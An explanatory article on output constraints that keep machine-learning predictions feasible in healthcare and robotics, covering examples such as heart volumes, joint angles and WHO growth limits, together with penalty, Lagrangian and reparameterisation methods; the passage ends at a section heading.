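# Preventing impossible predictions in healthcare and robotics with output constraints

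## What an infeasible prediction is

Output constraints are rules that limit what a machine-learning model may return. A prediction that breaks one of these rules is infeasible. The rules are useful where some predictions are physically impossible, such as a negative drug concentration or a robot joint bent past its mechanical stop. *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019) applied such constraints early on to both healthcare and robotics, with one model for treatment decisions in intensive care and another for human arm movement. Researchers have since built more general constraint layers, final network layers that turn any raw output into a permitted one. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) describes one for rules that change with the input.

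### Two impossible outputs

The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, fills with blood and then contracts. Cardiologists measure its volume at both moments: the end-diastolic volume (EDV), when the chamber is fullest, and the end-systolic volume (ESV), when it is emptiest. From these they calculate the ejection fraction (EF), the share of the blood that a beat pumps out:

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

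End-diastolic volume (EDV) is by definition larger than end-systolic volume (ESV), but a model that estimates the two separately can get the order wrong. Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, trained a network to estimate both from heart ultrasound images. Its average error was 13.3 mL for ESV and 20.5 mL for EDV, in patients whose volumes averaged about 46 and 94 mL. Errors of that size would not reverse the order for an average heart. But a hypothetical patient with a weak heart might have a true EDV of 150 mL and a true ESV of 125 mL. If the model underestimates EDV by 20.5 mL and overestimates ESV by 13.3 mL, it predicts an EDV of 129.5 mL and an ESV of 138.3 mL. These volumes imply that the ventricle gains blood by contracting, with an ejection fraction of about −7%.

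Each volume in this example is off by less than 14%, but the ejection fraction changes from 17% to an impossible value. *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to the subtraction in the formula, which amplifies small errors in the two volumes. Many systems still estimate the two volumes separately. *VIDS-Seg* (2026), a model for children's heart ultrasound, calculates each volume from its own outline of the ventricle and combines them only in the final formula.

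Forecasts of human movement can go wrong in a similar way. A robot that hands parts to a worker needs to estimate where the worker's arm will be a moment from now, and a motion model can supply that estimate as a list of joint angles. When a person raises a straight arm forwards and upwards, it stops near the vertical, about 180 degrees from where it hung. The network can still output 230 degrees, because it treats that number no differently from 130. Such a forecast puts the arm behind the person's back by a route that no shoulder allows, and a robot that plans around it will clear the wrong space.

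### Networks, losses and errors

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of a scan, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and returns an output. Training sets the weights. Developers collect examples for which they already have the right answer, run the network on them and compute the training loss, a single number for how far the outputs lie from the answers. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, give the loss in a standard form:

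L = (1/N) Σ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λR

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the right answer for example i, and ŷᵢ is the network's output for it. The loss l measures the gap between the two, commonly as the squared difference when predictions are numerical. R is a regularisation term, which typically keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength.

Researchers often report the finished model's accuracy as root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. RMSE is in the same units as the prediction and gives more weight to large errors. For example, angle errors of 2, 2, 2 and 10 degrees average 4 degrees, but their RMSE is about 5.3 degrees.

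An error figure describes a model's performance on the inputs used to measure it. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the inputs a model receives in use. If a hospital replaces its scanner, or a motion model trained on laboratory recordings starts to receive signals from cheap wearable sensors, the old error figure may no longer hold.

### The feasible set

For a given input x, the feasible set C(x) contains every output the developers permit. A prediction outside C(x) is infeasible, even if it is close to the true value.

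The rules that define this set are inequalities or equalities. "ESV must not exceed EDV" is an inequality. An equality fixes a quantity exactly. For example, the predicted positions of an elbow and a wrist must be one forearm's length apart, and the probabilities a model gives to a complete list of mutually exclusive diagnoses must add up to 1. Equalities are much harder to satisfy by chance, because an inequality usually allows a whole region of predictions, while an equality allows only a thin surface. A network that can output any real numbers will almost never hit that surface exactly.

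Some constraints are fixed. An ejection fraction, for example, must lie between 0 and 1 for every patient. Others are input-dependent, so C(x) changes from one input to the next. Brosowsky and colleagues built a network that locates the eyes and nose in a photograph. They required the predicted points to fall inside a box around the face, whose position varies between photographs. They also required the eyes to lie above the nose, which, like the rule about the two heart volumes, relates outputs to one another. For a vehicle or a mobile robot, the permitted paths are those that avoid the obstacles its sensors currently detect. Developers can describe a fixed set in advance, but an input-dependent set needs a new description for every prediction. Min and Azizan list several enforcement methods that cannot handle sets that change in this way.

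A hard constraint is a rule that every output must satisfy, for every input. A soft constraint is a rule that training encourages but the trained model may break. Developers usually impose a soft constraint by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the violation. Brosowsky and colleagues define a guarantee to mean that the output lies in the permitted set for all values of the weights, all constraints of the chosen type and all inputs. The guarantee covers every case rather than an average, and it doesn't depend on the training data, so it holds even for a badly trained network. "Hard" and "soft" describe how firmly developers enforce a rule, not how serious it is, so even a law of anatomy without exceptions is a soft constraint if developers enforce it only with a penalty.

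### Feasible, accurate and safe

A prediction is feasible if it lies in C(x) and accurate if it is close to the true value. It is safe if acting on it does not expose anyone to unacceptable harm. A prediction can have any one of these properties without the others.

A prediction can easily be feasible without being accurate. In *Anatomically Constrained Transformers for Echocardiogram Analysis* (2025), the network's raw estimate of ejection fraction passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so the model cannot predict −7% or 130%. It could still predict 60%, a normal reading, for a patient whose true ejection fraction is 25%, a sign of serious heart failure. This error would be unsafe because a doctor who believed the prediction might withhold treatment.

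A method can score well on accuracy and still make infeasible predictions. *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (Painchaud, Skandarani et al., 2020) compared 11 methods that outline the parts of the heart in MRI images. It measured accuracy with the Dice index, which scores the overlap between a computed outline and an expert's from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). It also checked every outline against 16 anatomical criteria, which rule out errors such as a hole in the heart muscle or two left ventricles in one image. The most accurate method had a Dice index of 0.926 but broke at least one criterion in 128 of 1,076 test images, or about 12%. Another method had a slightly lower index of 0.913 and broke a criterion in 55 images. Choosing between these two on accuracy alone would therefore favour the method with more than twice as many invalid images. The comparison also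 included a network trained with a soft constraint, which pulled its outlines towards realistic heart shapes. This network still produced 139 invalid images, but it differed from the others in more than its constraint, so the comparison cannot establish whether the constraint reduced violations.

A feasible output can still be unsafe if the rules leave out a hazard. For example, a command may keep every joint of a robot arm within its mechanical range but drive the gripper into a person. The command is feasible if C(x) is defined only by joint limits. Developers can add the person's position to the rules, which shrinks C(x) and excludes the command, but the protection then depends on how accurately and reliably a sensor reports that position. Some infeasible outputs do no damage. A forecast that puts a shoulder half a degree past its limit may be very accurate and harmless for most purposes.

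### Why ordinary networks break obvious limits

The loss formula above has no term for C(x), and the loss falls as outputs approach the recorded answers from either side. If the true shoulder angle is 179 degrees and the limit is 180, predictions of 177 and 181 degrees have the same squared error, 4, though only 177 is possible. Min and Azizan observe that such small violations occur even on familiar inputs. The risk is greatest when the true answer is close to the limit. Making the network bigger doesn't rule out violations. A large enough network can provably approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, but even a very close approximation of a function that always respects a limit can cross that limit in places.

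Impossible combinations also arise because the loss often scores each part of the output separately. Korshunova, Burms and colleagues came second of 192 teams in a 2016 contest to estimate two ventricular volumes, ESV and EDV, from MRI scans. Their main networks shared early layers between the two volumes but used separate final layers, and the contest scored each volume separately, so a reversed pair received no extra penalty. They also tried a version that processed every frame of the heartbeat and took the minimum and maximum volumes, which makes a reversal impossible. It worked, but it needed longer training and never matched the results of their main models. *High Resolution Isotropic 3D Cine imaging with Automated Segmentation* (2025) applies the same method after the network has run, using software to measure the ventricle in all frames and take the smallest volume as ESV and the largest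 as EDV.

In image segmentation, the separate parts of a prediction are pixels. A twenty-pixel hole in the heart wall is anatomically absurd, but it adds very little to a loss computed over tens of thousands of pixels. *An artificial intelligence tool for automated analysis* (Mariscal-Harana, Asher and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness in heart MRI, where a network that does well pixel by pixel can mark heart tissue near the stomach or leave a gap in the ventricle's side wall. The median errors of the paper's own tool were within the range of differences between human readers, but the tool still has a checking step after the network, which deletes stray regions outside the heart and flags harder cases for a clinician.

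Far from the training data, training does not even push the network towards correct answers. Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well but give different outputs everywhere else, and the loss does not favour settings whose outputs stay feasible there. Violations are therefore concentrated where examples are sparse or the inputs have shifted. In the arm-movement experiment of Yang and colleagues, an unconstrained network placed 0.05% of its predicted probability on infeasible shoulder angles in the training data and 18.4% in test data with added sensor noise. Prediction error followed a related pattern in the contest entry of Korshunova and colleagues, where a few unusual patients, some with hardly any usable image slices, accounted for most of the total.

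Ordinary testing can easily miss infeasible predictions. Brosowsky and colleagues point out that networks tend to be accurate on new data on average but still risk behaving unpredictably in rare cases, and that a finite test set gives only limited evidence about an infinite range of inputs. A model can have a low RMSE over a thousand typical patients and still predict a negative ejection fraction for the next patient, whose heart barely contracts.

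## Writing down which outputs are impossible

Every method of enforcing constraints starts from a written description of the feasible set C(x). A constraint layer applies whatever rules the developers give it, including wrong ones. If a hard constraint excludes a patient's true value, the model cannot return that value, however much training data it has.

To write down which outputs are impossible, developers can list each output with its unit, collect its limits, write each limit as an equation or inequality, test these rules against past records, and then ask a domain expert to approve them. Much of the evidence on how such limits fail comes from data cleaning, where researchers use them to find errors in medical records. An output constraint built from the same limits would exclude the values they flag as errors.

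### From a list of outputs to a set of rules

*Agreement of the Watson and Hume–Weyers Equations with Total Body Water* (2026), a study of adults' body composition, has a typical list of limits. It allows weights of 30 to 200 kg, heights of 120 to 220 cm, systolic blood pressures of 50 to 260 mmHg and diastolic pressures of 30 to 160 mmHg. The ranges are deliberately broad to keep extreme values that could be real.

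Separate ranges for each measurement let through many impossible combinations. A systolic pressure of 60 with a diastolic pressure of 150 passes both blood-pressure ranges, although diastolic pressure is by definition the lower of the two. Someone who weighs 200 kg and is 120 cm tall passes the weight and height ranges, with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 139. The study caught such cases by limiting BMI to between 10 and 70. It also required the recorded parts of the body's mass to add up to the person's weight, to within 0.5 kg.

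Rules that relate measurements to one another may also hold more widely than fixed ranges. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, gives the example of haemoglobin and haematocrit, two blood measurements that vary between people but must be consistent with each other. He presents the wider idea as a hypothesis with limited evidence so far.

In healthcare, the limits can come from medical knowledge. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) lists its forms, including rules from clinical guidelines, formulas for clinical indices and thresholds that divide a measurement into ranges such as low and normal. For a robot, the limits can come from the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives joint ranges, top speeds and motor ratings.

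Domain experts can state many of these rules without knowing machine learning, as Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The paper defines a constraint by the inputs it applies to, a set of output values for each of those inputs, and whether the output must lie inside or outside that set. An expert often knows only the allowed outputs or only the impossible ones. For example, a cardiologist can say that an end-systolic volume (ESV) above the end-diastolic volume (EDV) is impossible, but may not be able to list the volumes that are possible for a particular patient.

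Suppose a network predicts an EDV of 120 mL and an ESV of 130 mL. The ejection fraction is then

(EDV − ESV) / EDV = (120 − 130) / 120 = −8.3%

The rule that excludes this prediction is 0 ≤ ESV ≤ EDV. Software usually needs each rule as a quantity that must not exceed zero, so developers split it in two:

−ESV ≤ 0

ESV − EDV ≤ 0

The prediction satisfies the first inequality and breaks the second by 10 mL. If EDV is above zero, the two inequalities together also keep the ejection fraction, 1 − ESV/EDV, between 0 and 1. Developers should add a small minimum, such as EDV ≥ 1 mL, to avoid dividing by zero.

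### Definitions, physical limits and norms

Some limits hold more firmly than others, and developers should record which kind each one is. A definitional limit, such as ESV ≤ EDV or a probability between 0 and 1, follows from the meaning of the terms. No patient can be an exception, so any record that violates the limit contains an error.

A physical limit is a fact about bodies or machines, such as how far a shoulder can turn. It rests on evidence that may be incomplete or apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a body temperature of 33 °C might normally suggest a loose probe, but doctors sometimes cool patients on purpose after a cardiac arrest.

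A norm is a rule for what people or machines should do, such as not exceeding a maximum dose or, in intensive care, treating a patient whose mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg.

| Output | Rule | Kind | Possible exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart volumes (mL) | 0 ≤ ESV ≤ EDV | Definition | None |
| Probabilities of a complete list of exclusive diagnoses | Each at least 0, sum equal to 1 | Definition | None |
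| Shoulder elevation (degrees) | At most 180 | Physical | Unusually flexible joints |
| Robot joint angle (degrees) | Within the mechanical stops | Physical | Damaged or modified arm |
| Drug dose (mg) | At most the agreed maximum | Norm | A clinician's decision for one patient |
| Motor torque (N·m) | At most the rated value | Norm | Short overloads the manufacturer allows |

A norm forbids things that can happen. Patients sometimes go untreated at a blood pressure of 60 mmHg, and a motor can briefly exceed its rated torque. Whether a norm belongs in C(x) therefore depends on the model's task. A rule based on the 65 mmHg threshold may be reasonable for a model that recommends treatment, but in a model that forecasts blood pressure, keeping every forecast at or above 65 would hide the drops that staff need to know about.

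Physical limits and norms also need different justifications. Developers can defend a physical limit with evidence that nothing beyond it occurs. To defend a norm, they need evidence that violating it does harm, or a decision by someone with the authority to forbid violations. Sirocchi and colleagues make a strong case for following clinical guidelines. They argue that an error is ethically unacceptable, however rare, if a known rule could have prevented it, and that hospitals may reject a model that is more accurate overall but fails on cases the existing protocol handles well. But guidelines are written for typical patients, and a clinician may have good reasons to accept a pressure of 62 mmHg in someone whose pressure is always low.

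Clinicians should therefore be able to override a norm for one patient and record a reason, while the definitional rules stay in force. This is much easier if developers store the norms separately from the other rules. Some norms are also meant to contradict the training data. Yang and colleagues imposed a racial fairness rule on a model that predicts reoffending because its training data were biased.

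### Testing the rules and signing them off

To test the rules, developers check whether the true outcome yᵢ in each past record lies in C(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the record's input. If an outcome breaks a definitional rule, either the record is wrong or the developers wrote the rule incorrectly. If it breaks a physical limit, either the record or the limit is wrong, and someone has to find out which. If it breaks a norm, clinicians may simply have departed from the rule in that case.

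A rule can wrongly exclude real patients even if no record in a test violates it. If the rule excludes a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none of them in n independent records is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A rule that no record in a thousand violates could therefore still exclude three real patients in every thousand.

Developers also need to run the test on raw records, because cleaning may already have removed the values that would break the rules. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) cleaned a widely used set of intensive-care records using two sets of limits that an earlier project had drawn up with clinicians. It deleted 5,402 measurements outside the wider limits and moved another 35,251, which fell outside only the narrower limits, to the nearest valid value. These were only 0.008% and 0.05% of the data, but some of the altered values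 may have come from the sickest patients. A test of the same limits on the cleaned records will find no violations.

The test should also include impossible outputs, such as the pair of 120 and 130 mL. A limit that is far too loose accepts every real record, so only an impossible example can show that it is too loose.

When a record breaks a rule, the best response is to check it against its source. The analysis plan of a British school trial, *The Active for Life Year 5 (AFLY5) school-based cluster randomised controlled trial*, describes how. The researchers compare an extreme value with the child's other measurements and accept it if it is consistent with them. If it isn't, they check the original data sheet and correct any typing error. They mark the values that remain doubtful and run the main analysis with and without them.

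*Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) deleted 19 records that contradicted themselves, such as a report of pain with "no pain" as its location. But it kept 20 children with a biologically implausible BMI and removed them only in a secondary analysis.

The expert who approves the rules should see each one in plain words, with its unit, its source, the patients it covers and the records it would exclude. Without this information, approval is weak evidence that a rule is correct. UNICEF's *Outliers and biologically-implausible values in population-based anthropometric surveys* (2026) explains that the current World Health Organization (WHO) limits for children's measurements came from expert opinion rather than from studies of what is biologically possible. Approval should also have an expiry date because, as Vallée notes,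 physiological knowledge is incomplete and changes.

### Limits that exclude real people

The best-documented failure concerns the earlier WHO limits, from 1995. They use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a child is above or below the average for a reference group of the same age and sex. A weight more than 5 standard deviations above average, or a height more than 3 above, counted as biologically implausible. *Validity of the WHO cutoffs for biologically implausible values* (Freedman, Lawman and colleagues, 2015) applied these limits to 26,480 American children and adolescents in a national health survey. The survey's software had flagged unusual entries as staff made them, and staff had to verify each one, so few errors were likely to remain.

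The limits flagged 277 children, almost all for very high values. Freedman and colleagues then checked these children against measurements that the limits did not use. Of 186 children flagged for a high weight or BMI, all but one had both a waist and an arm circumference in the top 5% for their age and sex. If the flagged values had been errors, these children's waists and arms should have been of all sizes. Height showed a similar but weaker pattern, with three quarters of the children flagged as too tall having legs in the top 5% for length. They concluded that most of the flagged high values were very likely correct.

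Deleting the flagged children would have lowered the estimated obesity rate from 16.0% to 15.5% overall, and from 18.3% to 16.6% among non-Hispanic black boys. A model that used the same limits as hard constraints could not have predicted these children's true measurements.

Freedman, Lawman and colleagues (2016) reached a similar result in *The prevalence and validity of high, biologically implausible values*, a larger study that used records of 8.8 million low-income children aged 2 to 4. The limits flagged 2.7% of the measurements, and 95% of those were very high. Most children whose weight or BMI was flagged as too high at one examination were flagged again at the next, which would be unlikely if the first value were a random mistake.

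One reason for the failure is that BMI does not follow a normal distribution. If it did, a z-score above 5 would occur about once in 4 million children, but in the national survey it was about 12,000 times more common. The reference group was also out of date. Researchers had measured those children between 1963 and 1994, and obesity had become far more common since then.

In 2016, after these findings, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised its upper limits from 5 to 8 for weight and BMI and from 3 to 4 for height. Its current software labels values beyond the limits "extreme (possibly implausible)" and leaves the original data unchanged.

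The new limits are close to the largest values in the national survey, and limits based on observed extremes can exclude future patients. If n patients and one future patient come from the same population, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest value, so the future patient exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). With 999 past records, an upper limit set at the maximum will exclude on average 10 of the next 10,000 patients. Freedman and colleagues likewise expected a larger survey to contain more extreme values.

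Cutting off a fixed percentage is worse, because it removes people even when every measurement is correct. *Factors associated with body mass index in children and adolescents* excluded the top and bottom 0.5% of weights and heights at each study centre, which removed 1,391 children and 3,712 adolescents. Developers can recognise such limits because the excluded values follow the accepted ones without a gap and agree with the same person's other measurements.

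Limits drawn from one population fail mainly in other groups, so developers should count violations separately for each group. In the national survey, the WHO limits flagged 1.93% of non-Hispanic black children and 0.59% of white children. UNICEF points out that the current WHO growth standards describe healthy children born at term, while surveys also include children born early and children with disabilities.

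Genetic conditions cause similar problems. Shyr, Tinker and colleagues (2026), in *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts*, found that boys with Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, grow about 13 cm taller than unaffected boys. A height limit based on unaffected boys would therefore wrongly exclude boys with the syndrome more often than other boys.

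Adjusting limits to the local population does not always help. A common method for nutrition surveys, known as SMART, excludes z-scores more than 3 above or below the survey's own average. UNICEF warns that this can hide overweight children where many others are undernourished. If the average weight-for-height score is −1.2, for example, the upper limit is 1.8. A child counts as overweight only above 2, so the cleaned data would contain no overweight children.

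### Unit mistakes and special codes

Unit mistakes in the records usually make a value wrong by a fixed factor. UNICEF gives the example of a child's length entered as 9.0 cm instead of 90 cm. Range limits catch this error. They also catch a heart rate of 780 beats per minute, which *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation* (2023) treats as missing when preparing intensive-care data.

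Range limits can miss unit errors when the two units differ by a small factor. A 70 kg adult weighs 154 pounds, and if someone enters 154 as kilograms, the value passes a range of 30 to 200 kg. If the person is 175 cm tall, the resulting BMI of about 50 also passes a range of 10 to 70. The mistake shows up only when the value is compared with the person's other weights. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data* used software that makes this comparison and looks specifically for pounds recorded as kilograms and heights recorded as weights. All of the software's checks together, including the removal of duplicates, excluded between 4.2% and 16% of the measurements in each group of participants.

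Developers can enter a limit in the wrong unit. If a motion model predicts shoulder angles in radians, a limit of 180 allows more than 28 full turns and never has any effect. If the model predicts degrees and the limit is 3.14, almost every prediction breaks it. A violation rate near 0% or 100% on past records is a reason to check the units first.

Special codes can look like impossible values. To protect privacy, the database that Wang and colleagues used lists the age of any patient older than 89 as 300. A seemingly sensible age limit of 120 years would remove all of these patients.

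### Rules that contradict each other

Rules that seem reasonable one at a time can leave C(x) empty, so that no output is permitted. Suppose the developers of the heart model add a rule, based on adults, that the heart must pump at least 40 mL per beat. They also add a limit based on body size, which for one small child allows an EDV of at most 35 mL. The rules for this child are:

EDV ≤ 35

ESV ≥ 0

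EDV − ESV ≥ 40

The first two rules imply that the heart pumps at most 35 mL, so the last one cannot hold. Checking the rules in pairs would miss the problem, because any two of them can hold together. Without ESV ≥ 0, for example, an EDV of 30 and an ESV of −10 would satisfy the rest. When all the rules are linear, as here, developers can use a linear-programming solver, standard optimisation software that either finds a permitted output or proves that none exists. They have to run it on many different inputs, since these rules work for adults and conflict only for small children.

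Correct definitional and physical rules cannot contradict each other, because the patient's true volumes satisfy all of them. If no output satisfies them all, a rule or an input must be wrong, and here it is the adult minimum. Norms can conflict without any factual mistake. For example, one rule may require a higher dose of a blood-pressure drug whenever pressure is below 65 mmHg, while another sets a maximum dose. No dose satisfies both rules for a patient who is already on the maximum and has a pressure of 60 mmHg. Clinicians have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and developers must separately choose what the system does if the rules still leave no allowed output during use.

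### Limits that depend on a measurement

An input-dependent rule can be correct and still produce the wrong limit if the input is wrong. If a dose is capped at 10 mg per kilogram, the cap for a 70 kg patient should be 700 mg, but entering the weight as 154 kg raises it to 1,540 mg. A dose of 1,400 mg then counts as feasible, and the violation rate stays at zero.

The same thing can happen to a robot that must keep its gripper at least 50 cm from a person. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 20 cm, the gripper may be only 30 cm away. If developers know that the sensor's error never exceeds 20 cm, they can require a measured distance of 70 cm, which guarantees a real distance of at least 50 cm. Developers should loosen physical limits, rather than tighten them, by enough to cover the error. For example, an error in a child's recorded body size could put the cap on EDV below the true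 volume.

A sensor fault is easier to see in the limits than in the outputs. A limit computed from a faulty sensor may freeze at one value, jump faster than a person can move, or disagree with the limit from a second sensor. Tests on past records may not reveal such faults if researchers have corrected the data. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide to preparing hospital records for prediction models, warns that a hospital may be unable to reproduce these corrections in live use, and that software updates can introduce new errors. Developers therefore also need to test input-dependent rules on uncorrected data from the equipment that will supply the inputs in live use.

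## Penalties, and outputs that cannot leave their limits

Developers can enforce the rules with a penalty in the training loss or with reparameterisation. In reparameterisation, the network predicts unconstrained numbers and a formula converts them into an output that always satisfies the rules.

### The penalty method

The loss with a penalty has two parts:

loss = prediction error + ω × violation

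The violation is zero for a feasible output. For the rule ESV − EDV ≤ 0, the violation is max(0, ESV − EDV), which is 10 mL for a predicted EDV of 120 mL and ESV of 130 mL. Developers choose the weight ω and often square the violation so that large violations count for more.

A network that reproduced every recorded answer exactly would satisfy every rule that those answers satisfy. Real networks make errors and real records contain noise, so the two parts of the loss compete. Suppose a noisy sensor recorded a shoulder angle of 183 degrees, and the limit is 180. For a prediction y at or above the limit, the loss on this record is

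(y − 183)² + ω(y − 180)²

This is lowest when y is 3/(1 + ω) degrees past the limit. A weight of 1 leaves a violation of 1.5 degrees and a weight of 99 leaves 0.03, but no finite weight removes it entirely. If developers don't square the violation, any weight of 6 or more brings the prediction to exactly 180 degrees. But that threshold depends on the size of the noise, which varies between records.

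Neither form of penalty guarantees that the network will stay within the limits on new inputs. The penalty affects the network only through the inputs used in training, and the finished network can still output any number. Developers can easily add more training inputs, because they don't need the right answer to calculate a violation, but they cannot include every possible input.

In *RAYEN*, Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the penalty weight on a path-planning task. Their networks had to plan a smooth path through a corridor within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The table gives the cost of the planned paths relative to the best feasible path, so only paths that break a limit can have a cost below 1. The violation is the squared distance to the nearest feasible plan. The last row is for RAYEN, the paper's own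 constraint layer, which needs no penalty.

| Penalty weight | Cost, familiar inputs | Violation, familiar inputs | Violation, shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.07 | 879 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.028 | 6,256 |
| 1,000 | 1.69 | 0.013 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 2.70 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| RAYEN | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |

On familiar inputs, a larger weight reduced violations but made the paths much less efficient. A weight of 100 looked like a good compromise there, but it produced the largest violations on shifted inputs. Testing only on familiar inputs would not have revealed this.

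### Weights that adjust during training

A penalty weight is hard to choose because it has no meaning beyond setting how much prediction error counts the same as one unit of violation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) add in *Position* that lowering the weight relaxes the rule but can look like routine tuning. In one of their examples, developers need seven full training runs to find a weight that meets a target for the network's size.

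Lagrangian methods adjust the weight automatically. Training starts with a small weight, often zero, and raises it while violations continue. *Optimization Learning* (2025) gives the update as

new weight = old weight + ρ × average violation

where ρ is a step size. If ρ is 0.1 and the average violation is 4 mL, the weight rises from 0 to 0.4. If the next round of training cuts the violation to 2 mL, the weight rises to 0.6. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) makes this update after each pass through the training data.

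The weight in this version can never fall. Ramirez and colleagues use the signed quantity g, here ESV − EDV, which is negative when the rule holds with room to spare:

new weight = max(0, old weight + ρ × g)

The weight now falls when the rule holds comfortably, and training can concentrate on accuracy.

The paper tests this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The adaptive method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. However, the fixed weights in this test multiplied g itself, which rewards the network for going further past the target. The paper explicitly excludes penalties that apply only to violations from its criticism, so the result is weaker evidence against them.

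A small example from the same paper shows why the difference matters. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The answer is the x at which sin(x) equals the limit. With a fixed weight c, the sum cos(x) + c sin(x) is lowest at x = π/2 if c is below 1, which exceeds the limit, and at x = 0 if c is above 1, which is needlessly cautious. No value of c gives the right answer. A penalty on the violation alone can get as close to the right answer as developers want if its weight is large enough.

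Adaptive weights add little to training time, about 5% in one of the paper's tests and under 2% in another. They can oscillate, and the basic method fails on the cosine example unless developers damp the updates. A weight that keeps growing often means the network cannot satisfy the rule, which may help developers find contradictory rules. But these methods still produce an ordinary network, with no guarantee that its outputs will obey the rules. *Optimization Learning* reports that they reduce violations, "sometimes substantially", and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a rule satisfied on the training data may fail on new data.

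### When a penalty is the better choice

Penalties suit rules that may be wrong. A model trained with a penalty based on the 1995 WHO limits, for example, could still predict the true weights of very heavy children if the data supported them strongly enough. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold.

Penalties also work for sets that are not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The paths around an obstacle do not form a convex set, because the average of a path on the left and a path on the right can hit the obstacle. Many constraint layers require a convex set, but a penalty only requires that the violation change smoothly enough for training to reduce it. Penalties are also easy to add. *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) chose a penalty over a Lagrangian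 method because it was convenient and took less computation to train, while acknowledging that it does not guarantee that the constraints are met.

Developers can combine a penalty with a hard constraint. In *DiffSlack*, Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) trained a vehicle path planner with 200 nonlinear constraints in two stages. They first used penalties to bring the raw outputs close to the feasible set, then added a layer that corrects the remaining violations. The layer works reliably only when the outputs are already close to that set, so the penalty stage makes the correction more likely to succeed.

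Some rules concern how an output responds to an input. For example, a higher dose should not lower the predicted drug concentration if everything else stays the same. Such a rule involves predictions for different inputs, so a layer that checks one output at a time cannot enforce it. Developers can instead calculate the slope of the response at many doses and penalise negative slopes. Some blood-glucose models use such directional penalties.

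*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes the adaptive form of the penalty, which has a separate weight for each point on a grid of inputs. The grid becomes impractically large when there are many inputs, so a second network can supply the weights. If that network is too small, it enforces averages of the rules rather than each rule. Even a fine grid leaves the response between its points unchecked.

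### Formulas that only give feasible outputs

Reparameterisation moves the rule from the loss into the network's last step. The backbone network produces raw numbers, which can take any value, and a fixed formula converts them into the output. Developers train the backbone through the formula, so it learns which raw numbers lead to accurate predictions. Most of the formulas use one of these functions:

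σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), the sigmoid, which is always between 0 and 1

softplus(a) = ln(1 + exp(a)), which is always positive

| Permitted outputs | Formula | What developers must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An interval from l to u | l + (u − l) × σ(a) | Both limits |
| Values above b | b + softplus(a) | The lower limit |
| Shares that add up to 1 | exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ), the softmax | The complete list of categories |
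| Values in increasing order | y₁ = a₁, then yₖ = yₖ₋₁ + softplus(aₖ) | The order |

A model can keep a shoulder angle between 0 and 180 degrees by computing it as 180 × σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid function and a is the raw value. A raw value of 0 then gives 90 degrees, and a raw value of 2 gives about 159. Some drug-concentration models use sigmoid bounds in the same way. For three exclusive diagnoses, softmax converts raw values of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula for ordered values adds a positive step to each value to get the next, so it suits the times at which a robot reaches successive points on its path.

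The limits can change with the input if developers can calculate them for each input. Brosowsky and colleagues use exp(a) + b to keep a value above a threshold b, and supply b along with the input.

### The two heart volumes

The rule 0 ≤ ESV ≤ EDV needs two raw numbers, a and b:

EDV = softplus(a)

ESV = EDV × σ(b)

Every a and b give a feasible pair, whatever the network's weights and however unusual the scan. Since exp(a) is positive, 1 + exp(a) is greater than 1 and its logarithm is positive, so EDV > 0. ESV is EDV multiplied by σ(b), which is between 0 and 1, so 0 < ESV < EDV.

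The ejection fraction is (EDV − ESV)/EDV = 1 − σ(b), which is always between 0 and 1. For example, if EDV is 120 mL and b is −0.4, σ(b) is about 0.40, ESV is about 48 mL and the ejection fraction is about 60%. An error in a changes both volumes by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ejection fraction. An error in b does affect it, and can still make a failing heart look healthy.

The formulas can produce any pair with 0 < ESV < EDV, using the raw numbers a = ln(exp(EDV) − 1) and b = ln(ESV/(EDV − ESV)). Mathematically, ESV can approach 0 or EDV but never equal either, which makes no practical difference here. However, rounding can make ESV equal EDV when b is very large, and can make EDV equal 0 when a is very negative. Using 1 + softplus(a) for EDV keeps it at 1 mL or more.

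### Corners and rays

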